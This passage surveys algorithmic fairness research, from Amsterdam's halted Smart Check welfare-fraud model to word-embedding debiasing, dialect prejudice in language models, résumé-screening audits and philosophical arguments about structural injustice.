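Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but he acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

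### The case that the safeguards worked

Amsterdam's approach can be seen as an example of responsible testing. The city chose a fairness norm, measured its model against it and stopped when the model failed, before using it permanently. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. After Rotterdam suspended the model, journalists found that it was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

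Amsterdam also allowed more outside scrutiny than most governments have. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of such systems in use are still rare. The journalists still had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

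The first test and the pilot are good evidence for this reading, but the approvals are not, because the data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte all backed a model that later failed. The test of the reweighted model was also falsely reassuring. The new disparities came to light only in the pilot, when the model was wrongly flagging real applicants.

The city's elected council might have asked harder questions, but it learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking for its decision. She thought that questions such as when profiling is justified were political and could not be answered with a checklist.

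The process was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped using the model, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, and Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, both found this hard to accept. Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

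Testing for discrimination may become easier for other Dutch authorities. In September 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reported that the data protection authority would let the tax authority use sensitive personal data, in exceptional cases, to check for discrimination. The regulator had earlier penalised the use of nationality to select people for checks.

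### The objection to investigating claimants

The Participation Council had a different complaint, which did not depend on the pilot's results. It called for an end to Smart Check in March 2022, two months before the city found bias in the first model. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said they had distrusted the project from the start because they wanted to know whether it would help or harm them.

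At the council's estimated fraud rate of 3%, 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A screening tool that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other 970 would flag about 49 honest applicants, so two-thirds of its flags would be false. Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so more of its flags could have been useful, but each false one could still expose an honest applicant to demands for bank records or a home visit.

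Like the norms applied to COMPAS, the city's norm did not limit how many people investigators could wrongly pursue, so meeting it could not resolve this objection. It also did not address why the city was building a tool to examine people on welfare rather than to help them. Van der Vliet and other advocates said claimants' real problems were rising living costs, constant paperwork and the city's distrust.

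Defenders of Smart Check can reply that the city has to check claims somehow. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which was more intrusive, and the caseworkers' screening had biases too. Van der Vliet did not dispute this: "But we have always said that." Her point supports reforming the whole process, but it doesn't rule out a better algorithm as part of the reform. Amsterdam cannot make all of the changes itself. A city spokesperson said that national law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

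Other claimants seem to share the council's doubts. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which benefit recipients who were offered a hypothetical right of appeal trusted AI only slightly more and remained fundamentally opposed to it. Amnesty International wants governments to keep AI out of such decisions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public-sector systems, would allow it under strict conditions. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds the question difficult, but suggests that preventing fraud might be better than optimising a system to detect it.

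In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government's use of SyRI, a system for identifying possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts. Making SyRI equally accurate for every group would not have resolved that objection.

De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The national benefits agency has tried something similar since 2022, using a model to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser before they get into debt. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of whom the agency had found through the model.

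Although the model was meant to help, the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that the agency could investigate parents using what they had told their advisers, because staff who looked for abuse could read the advisers' notes. In December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the agency was still using the model and had not entered it in the public register.

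## Language models from word associations to dialect prejudice

Amsterdam could count the people its model wrongly flagged because the model had one task. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from huge amounts of text, and people then use them for many tasks, such as ranking job applicants, moderating posts or answering questions about history. A researcher looking for bias therefore has to choose what to test. Several times since 2016, a fix that passed one test has left a bias that another test could detect.

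### Words as lists of numbers

Computers need words in numerical form. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. If every vector has length 1, the similarity of two words is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, which runs from −1 to 1:

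cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular word embedding that represents each word from Google News articles as a vector of 300 numbers. The difference between two vectors captures a relationship between the words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can solve analogies by arithmetic. The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

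The researchers then generated 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten US crowd workers to judge each one. At least half the workers considered 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and at least half saw a stereotype in 29, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". To show how such stereotypes could do harm, Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine comparing two computer science students' web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. In the embedding, computing terms are closer to male names, so John's page could rank higher.

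Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. Their version replaces speed with similarity. For a word w and two sets of words, A and B, the association is:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

Princeton University's *Biased bots* describes a test of a word embedding built from 840 billion words of web text. In that embedding, female names were closer to family words such as "wedding", and male names to career words such as "salary". African American names were closer to unpleasant words than European American names were.

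Some associations reflected real differences, such as men holding 77% of US programming jobs. An embedding records prejudice and an unequal job market in the same way. Even an accurate association can cause errors when a program applies it to one person. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", but Google Translate turned the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" and the Turkish for "he or she is a nurse" into "she is a nurse".

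### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a method of debiasing. It has four steps:

1. Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtract one vector from the other in each. The differences are not identical, partly because words like "man" have several uses, so find the single direction that best accounts for all ten. Call it g.
2. List the words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and leave out words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen".
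3. Remove the part of each neutral word's vector w that lies along g, then rescale the result to length 1. The part that remains is w − (w · g)g, where w · g is the similarity between the word and the gender direction.
4. Adjust gendered pairs so that both words are equally close to every neutral word. "Babysit", for example, ends up as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

This invented example uses three numbers per word, the first of which is the gender direction.

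| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Engineer | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

The method applies a fairness norm to words instead of people by requiring a neutral word to be equally close to both words in each gendered pair. Meeting this requirement exactly loses information when the paired words differ in more than gender. For example, to "grandfather" a regulation is to exempt existing cases from it, but "grandmother" has no such meaning. The researchers offered a gentler version for uses where such distinctions matter.

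### What remained after debiasing

In the example, none of the three words now leans towards either gender. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" (their similarity falls only from 0.87 to 0.80) and far from "engineer" (a similarity of 0). Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the same thing happens in real embeddings.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest male associations and the 500 with the strongest female ones, leaving out words gendered by definition. After debiasing, a program sorted the words into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the original gender associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words and used it to predict the original associations of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 50%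 for random guessing. A second debiasing method, which trained a new embedding from scratch, left a similar amount of gender information in place.

The practical danger is in hiring, where a program can learn to favour words that cluster with other male-associated words, much as Amazon's résumé software favoured "executed" and "captured".

These tests used the most strongly gendered words, so they probably overstate how much gender information remains in an average word. Some words also belong together for reasons other than gender, as "mathematician" and "geometry" do, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that neutral words could carry gender indirectly. Still, a developer who checked only the gender direction would have found no bias. Arvind Narayanan, who helped develop the association test, opposed trying to "sanitize" language. He wanted developers to keep the associations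 and state explicitly which ones a system may act on.

### The same message in two dialects

Chatbots had a version of the same problem. They gave flattering answers when asked directly about Black people. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested them without mentioning race, using African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. One example pairs a tweet that begins "I be so happy when I wake up" with a standard English version that begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

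The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular word. For each word x, they compared the two versions:

association = average of log [P(x | African American English) ÷ P(x | standard English)]

The study measured how much African American English changed the probability of a word, with a positive value meaning that the dialect made the word more likely. It used 2,019 tweets with translations, and unrelated tweets in each dialect, to test 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of the dialect, the top words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Experiments with Appalachian English and with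 garbled text suggested that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not fully explain the difference.

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs that mostly required a degree, such as professor and economist.

The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. Models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the models were told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard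 English. No court decides cases like this, and most of the models were small, early ones that nobody would use as a judge, so the rates are weak evidence about real trials. But the gap shows that dialect alone could change a model's decision.

### What human feedback changed

Companies improve chatbots by having people rate answers and training the model to give the kind they prefer. To see whether this reduced prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. They took the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans and the five it associated most strongly with the dialect. The table shows how favourably people rated those adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

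| | Asked about African Americans | Shown African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.05 | −1.03 |

The model's statements about Black people improved greatly, while its judgments of their dialect changed so little that the difference could be due to chance. The gap between the two more than doubled. Larger models showed a similar pattern, with less open prejudice and more prejudice based on dialect.

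Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to hide their racism. A simpler description is that the training corrected answers to the questions developers thought to ask. Insults about Black people are easy to recognise and remove, but a rater who sees one low score for one tweet has no reason to suspect that the dialect caused it. The evidence on training comes from one pair of models, which may have differed in ways besides training.

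Training may also add bias. Reward models guide a chatbot's training by predicting people's ratings. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that these models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often gave them lower scores. The dialect also makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets used for initial training.

### Dialect prejudice in newer models

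The prejudice persists in models newer than GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

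| Question | Average change, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The question about tone partly concerns the conventions of formal writing, so a large gap there is not surprising. The results for intelligence and hireability are harder to excuse, because the two versions had the same content.

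Törnberg also tested names, changing only the first name in 211 short biographies. This time all 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more hireable than people with white-associated names, by an average of 3 points. Yet 18 of the 19 rated the same people as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. He suspects developers corrected the one bias that auditors most often look for. The study did not examine how the models were trained, but his explanation fits the results. An audit that swapped names and asked only about hiring would have found a small advantage for Black applicants and missed the much larger penalty for dialect.

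Even tests of dialect can understate bias if models rate each text separately. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects was larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. Employers often use models to rank people against each other, which is closer to rating the tweets together. Telling the models which dialect they were reading widened the gap further. Hofmann and colleagues had found the reverse when they named the race, so developers may have trained models to respond carefully to the word "Black" but not to the name of the dialect.

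Kondapally and colleagues then tried to turn counterfactual fairness into a training method. They trained models to give each tweet in African American English the score that its standard English version had received. This training narrowed the gap between the dialects for some traits when a model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when the model compared them side by side.

A positive tone can also hide a stereotype from a test that checks only for negative language. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three smaller models still produced stereotypes about African Americans' upbringings, but phrased them in glowing terms.

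### Résumé tests that disagree

Many researchers have tested language models by giving them identical résumés with different names. The norm is that changing the name should not change the result. These experiments hold qualifications constant, unlike the study of pymetrics, which used records of real applicants. They have found bias in opposite directions.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that turn whole documents into vectors. A recruiter could use such a model to find the résumés most similar to a job description. They added 120 names to more than 500 real résumés and matched them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%.

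Men with Black-associated names did worst. According to the researchers' university (University of Washington, 2024), the models never preferred them to men with white-associated names. The models preferred them to women with Black-associated names in 15% of tests, and preferred the women in 67%. As in *Gender Shades*, testing race and gender separately would have missed this pattern.

The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, not of applicants, so it measures how often there was a gap but not how large it was. The result also depends on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to match the US population. Using a different frequency rule to choose names could reverse which race the models favoured in most tests. Part of the bias may therefore be a preference for common names, although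 a Black applicant with a rare name would lose out whatever the cause.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 chat models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a Black- or white-associated name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so its overall gap was:

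(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

This is larger than the 1.6-point gap that economists had found with fictitious applications to large companies. Every later model either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. A positive number means a gap in favour of white or male applicants, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

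| | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues think developers first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. The data fit that account, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, and some of the most neutral models were not among the newest. Gao and colleagues object to a preference in either direction, since a fair screener should treat equally qualified people alike.

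The gaps can be much larger when the task is more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple tests in which an instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company's description made little difference.

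Small changes in the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking three leading models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The models' explanations did not help detect the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

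Comparing groups can also miss a bias against résumés with names if the penalty is the same for each group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one model gave an underqualified résumé a lower score when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none.

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Wilson and Caliskan used models that measure similarity, while the other researchers asked for decisions from chat models, which have had more training in how to answer people. An employer cannot assume that a result for one model and prompt applies to another. It also cannot count on its staff to correct a biased ranking. In a later University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between candidates. They showed little bias without AI recommendations, but when a simulated AI gave them biased recommendations, they followed its bias.

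### Moving race to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal calculations. As a model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for applicants of each race and used the difference to find a direction, u, that represents race. They did the same for gender. For each activation v, the correction is:

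v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The correction moves every applicant to that midpoint, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues did nearly the same thing to words nine years earlier, but they set the position to zero instead of a midpoint.

The correction might therefore fail in the same way if the model could still infer race from other patterns. Karvonen and Marks partly address this concern by measuring the hiring decisions themselves. The gap fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually below 1. The correction also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, even though they had not used college names to find the direction.

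The method reduced scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. It also requires access to a model's internals, which an employer using a commercial chatbot does not have. The researchers tested only Black and white applicants, and men and women. Nobody in the study wrote in African American English, so it is unclear whether the correction would reduce the penalty for dialect.

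### When people should be treated differently

A fair model ignores race and gender in résumé tests, but ignoring them in every question would produce mistakes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US military conscription, which applies to men but not women. A model that gave both the same answer about their legal duties would be wrong about one of them. The harm of a remark can also depend on the group it targets. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because it draws on a stereotype about Muslims.

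The question about conscription is descriptive and can be answered by checking the law, while the question about insults is normative and depends on a judgement about values. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions of both kinds across eight scenarios and tested ten models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) quotes the definitions of their two measures. Difference awareness is a model's ability to treat groups differently, and contextual awareness is its ability to do so "only when it should". Both are needed because a model that always treated groups differently would do well on the first and badly on the second.

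More recent models can still fail to distinguish between groups when they should. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 the questions in 22 combinations of wording. In one normative scenario, its contextual awareness never fell below 0.96 out of 1, meaning it seldom drew a distinction it shouldn't have. But its difference awareness ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, so it often missed distinctions it should have drawn. The wide range is also a reason not to trust a score from a single prompt.

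A model may score low on descriptive questions because it doesn't know the law, so *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on only the normative questions. But those questions require someone to decide which distinctions are right, and people who disagree with those decisions have little reason to accept the scores.

Wang and colleagues found that existing debiasing methods could backfire on these questions. A model trained to ignore gender everywhere may also ignore it when asked about conscription. This supports choosing a norm for each use, as Narayanan suggested for word embeddings. An employer could apply Karvonen and Marks's correction when a model screens résumés and turn it off when it answers questions about the law.

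### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. To be truthful, a model must, among other things, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. To keep it neutral, developers must not deliberately build ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its main example of such an ideology.

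The order criticises an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, in pictures that users requested. Wang and colleagues would have reason to object to these pictures too, since a model that ignores race and sex will get history wrong. But the order also lists unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the ideas it associates with DEI. Researchers use these ideas to explain why a model might penalise a dialect, or treat Black men worse than Black women.

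The order sets no statistical test and covers only models that the government buys. Its neutrality principle concerns judgements that developers build in on purpose. A preference for Black applicants that resulted from deliberate training could violate it, but an unintended penalty for African American English would be harder to treat as a violation. The federal retreat from disparate impact in employment law also shifts attention from results to intent.

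### What laboratories test

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both included results in theirs from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of questions that academic researchers had released in 2021. Each question comes in two versions. In the first, the text does not contain the answer. For example, a model might be told that a man and a woman took a maths class and then asked who found it difficult. The correct reply is that there is not enough information. The second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype.

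The benchmark's bias score for the second version is:

bias = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype ÷ answers that name either person) − 1

A score of 0 means the model's answers favor neither the stereotype nor its opposite, and 1 means they always match the stereotype. The first version tests whether a model guesses from a stereotype, and the second tests whether it ignores the facts to avoid a stereotype. This makes BBQ better than a test that rewards a model for never distinguishing between people.

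BBQ identifies people's groups openly, through descriptions or names. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its most favourable answers in this situation, so a good BBQ score is weak evidence about how a model treats someone whose race it can infer only from their writing. BBQ's short questions also lack the company details that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's résumé tests. Laboratories could fill both gaps with existing methods. At least two studies of dialect have used the 2,019 pairs of tweets, and a company could run them on each new model before release, separately and side by side.

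## The argument that fairness norms leave structural injustice in place

Meeting a fairness norm has often left a larger problem where it was. A better label for the health-care score would not stop Black patients from receiving less care for the same illnesses, and equally accurate face recognition would not stop police from searching for Black people more often. Several philosophers and social scientists think this follows from the way fairness norms work. Their argument has three steps:

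1. A fairness norm compares a system's outputs across groups at a single decision.
2. Structural injustice lies mostly in what happens before and after that decision.
3. A system can therefore meet the norm and still help to maintain the injustice.

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black residents want a mortgage. White families there have more savings, so 600 of the white residents can afford a deposit and apply, compared with 300 of the Black residents. The bank approves half the applicants in each group, which satisfies demographic parity. Yet 30% of the white residents get a mortgage and only 15% of the Black residents do. Naudts (2024) argues more generally in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* that a norm may share out loans or jobs fairly at one moment, but only among people who were already able to apply. Even if both groups are equally likely to be wrongly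 refused, someone with money and free time is better placed to contest the refusal afterwards, as Hoffmann notes in *Where fairness fails* (2019).

Inequality can also affect which models developers build. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets about 3.4 times as much money per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use this example to show how funding affects which problems people work on. If nobody chooses to work on a disease, a fairness test cannot detect the bias against patients who have it.

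In its modest form, the conclusion is that passing a fairness test is poor evidence that a system does not contribute to structural injustice. In its strong form, it is that fairness norms themselves do harm, because institutions adopt them in place of reform.

### Bad algorithms and narrow goods

Hoffmann traces the problem to US discrimination law, from which computer scientists took many of their ideas. She describes three limits of that law that she thinks they also adopted.

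In 1978, the legal scholar Alan Freeman argued that US courts treated discrimination as the misconduct of particular bad actors and made victims prove a narrow chain of cause and effect. Hoffmann thinks research on algorithms has replaced the bad actor with "bad data" or a "bad algorithm". Engineers look for the faulty part and treat any harm they can't trace to one as someone else's problem. The repair of the health-care score, which changed only the label, fits this description well.

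The law also tends to consider one axis of disadvantage at a time. Crenshaw found that Black women lost discrimination cases partly because courts compared them with Black men when the claim was about race, and with white women when it was about sex. Kearns and colleagues proposed testing more combinations of groups, but Hoffmann objects that this takes the groups as given and ignores how institutions come to rank them. She adds that looking for disadvantage can leave advantage unexamined. For example, auditors ask why a program fails darker-skinned women, but seldom ask why its developers treated lighter-skinned men as the normal case.

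Finally, discrimination law focuses narrowly on rights, opportunities and resources. A building without wheelchair access excludes people no matter how fairly its owners share out what is inside. Hoffmann also cites the search results for "black girls" that Noble documented, which harmed the girls' dignity in a way that an apology or compensation could not easily repair.

This concern for dignity is separate from the three-step argument, since search results that degrade these girls would be wrong even if every earlier and later decision about them were fair. It also shows a weakness in judging fairness by comparing groups, because a search engine could achieve parity by degrading girls of every race equally. Hoffmann does not regard any of the three limits as a "fatal diagnosis", but she thinks no change to code or training data will remove them.

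Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, reaches a similar view through political philosophy. She argues that most fairness norms are rules for distributing either material goods, such as loans, or computational ones, such as accuracy. Young had objected to theories of justice that dealt only with distribution, because changing a distribution can leave the processes that produced it in place.

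In Kasirzadeh's example, Mandy is a low-paid single mother of two in a city where a large technology company has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and she can't afford anywhere else. Under public pressure, the company offers residents low-interest loans, using an algorithm that satisfies equal opportunity. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company boasts that it has "operationalized social justice". Her rent remains unaffordable, so she will probably end up deep in debt.

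The example of Mandy is an imperfect test of equal opportunity, a norm that protects applicants who would repay. If Mandy cannot repay, the norm never required anyone to lend to her. The company is also clearly at fault, whereas nobody did anything wrong in Young's example of Sandy. But the example does support Kasirzadeh in one respect, because a more careful lender would not have made flats any cheaper.

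Her remedy is Young's idea of forward-looking responsibility, which holds that people who take part in an unjust process share a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others. On this view, the company owes the city more than a fair loan formula because it has the power to influence housing and Mandy does not.

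### Accurate predictions in an unequal society

A system that predicts well and treats equal risks equally is a harder case for defenders of fairness norms. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) imagine a US mortgage lender whose algorithm does both. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple in a district where lenders once refused loans to Black residents, and where there are still underfunded schools and a polluting highway. The lender refuses all three, along with a fourth applicant who is just as likely to default but has had no comparable disadvantages.

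A lender that treats applicants with the same predicted risk of default in the same way seems to follow a basic principle of fair procedure, which is to treat like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that these applicants are alike only in their risk. Structural injustice is a confounder, a hidden cause that affects both the inputs, such as the applicant's postcode, and the outcome, default. The predictions stay accurate for as long as the injustice lasts, so checking their accuracy will never reveal it. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature could help predict default, because districts that lenders once avoided tend to have fewer trees and more pavement that gives off heat.

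Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want decision-makers to avoid "doxastic negligence", forming a belief about how to treat someone based only on an algorithm's output. A lender should consider alternatives to refusal, such as a lower interest rate, and ask how a refusal would affect the applicant's life. If the lender can't tell how much injustice has contributed to the risk, it should give a disadvantaged applicant the benefit of the doubt.

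The problem with this advice is that it relies on the judgement of the people who apply it. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach themselves think decision-makers' biases are more likely to match existing injustice than to oppose it. That is a good reason to adopt a written rule that gives applicants the benefit of the doubt rather than allow more discretion. The judges in Albright's study used their discretion to impose cash bail on Black defendants more often.

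Kassam and Marino (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* that an algorithm is racially discriminatory if its use harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, the ranking of racial groups in a society. Their most persuasive point is that even a perfectly accurate algorithm can discriminate in this way. If a company's managers are racist and promote Black employees less often, a hiring algorithm trained to predict promotions could be right about every applicant, and the company would then hire fewer Black people because of its own racism. The algorithm would satisfy error-rate parity and calibration but not demographic parity, so the example counts against fairness norms based on accuracy but not against all norms that compare groups.

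The insurance industry's usual standard, actuarial fairness, is that premiums should match expected claims. Low-income drivers tend to claim more often because they can't absorb small losses, and Black Americans are poorer on average. Accurate premiums can therefore cost Black drivers more, which makes them poorer still.

Kassam and Marino's test can justify treating racial groups differently. They draw on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that imprisonment does more damage to Black communities because of the way US criminal justice already treats them. In the COMPAS debate, detention was worthwhile when a defendant's risk r, multiplied by the benefit b of preventing a crime, exceeded the cost c of detaining someone. If detaining a Black defendant does a further harm k to the community, the rule becomes:

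r > (c + k)/b

If b is four times c, and k is a fifth of c, the threshold is 30% for Black defendants and 25% for everyone else.

Another legal scholar, Deborah Hellman, objects that a benefit to some members of a group can't make up for unfairness to others. Kassam and Marino concede a lot when they reply that fairness may not be the central value in fighting racism. Under the thresholds above, a white defendant with a 27% risk would stay in jail while a Black defendant with the same risk would go home, and anyone who thinks fairness matters to individuals will count that against the proposal. The size of k is also uncertain because lenient thresholds could harm Black communities too, as Corbett-Davies and Goel warned.

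### The same person with a different race

One norm, counterfactual fairness, already considers what happens before a decision. It uses a causal model to work out what result a person would have got with a different race or gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that such comparisons rest on a mistake about what race and sex are.

Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished when researchers compared men and women within each department. Women had applied more often to departments that turned most people away. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram in which sex affects admission by two routes, one direct and one through the choice of department. To isolate the direct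 route for mathematics, a researcher imagines sending every application to that department and changing only the applicant's reported sex:

P(admitted | do(male), do(maths)) − P(admitted | do(female), do(maths))

Here "do" means setting the value instead of observing it. The method depends on modularity, the assumption that changing one arrow in the diagram leaves the others unchanged.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think modularity fails for social categories. A cause exists separately from its effect, as a thrown rock does from the window it breaks. But August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is summer there by definition. They suggest that Sunday Mass is likewise part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. One Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing the religion, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, it would make little sense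 to keep calculating the effects of "being Catholic" as if the religion were the same.

They say that sex is also partly made up of social relations. Part of what it means to be a woman in the United States is that people associate mathematics with men and steer women towards other subjects. If men and women applied to mathematics departments equally often, sex would mean something different. How women would fare in that world therefore does not show whether departments discriminate against them now.

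The social meaning of a trait matters. An admissions officer might reject everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but it would resemble sexism only if society as a whole sorted people by their earlobes, for example by encouraging people with one type to study the humanities.

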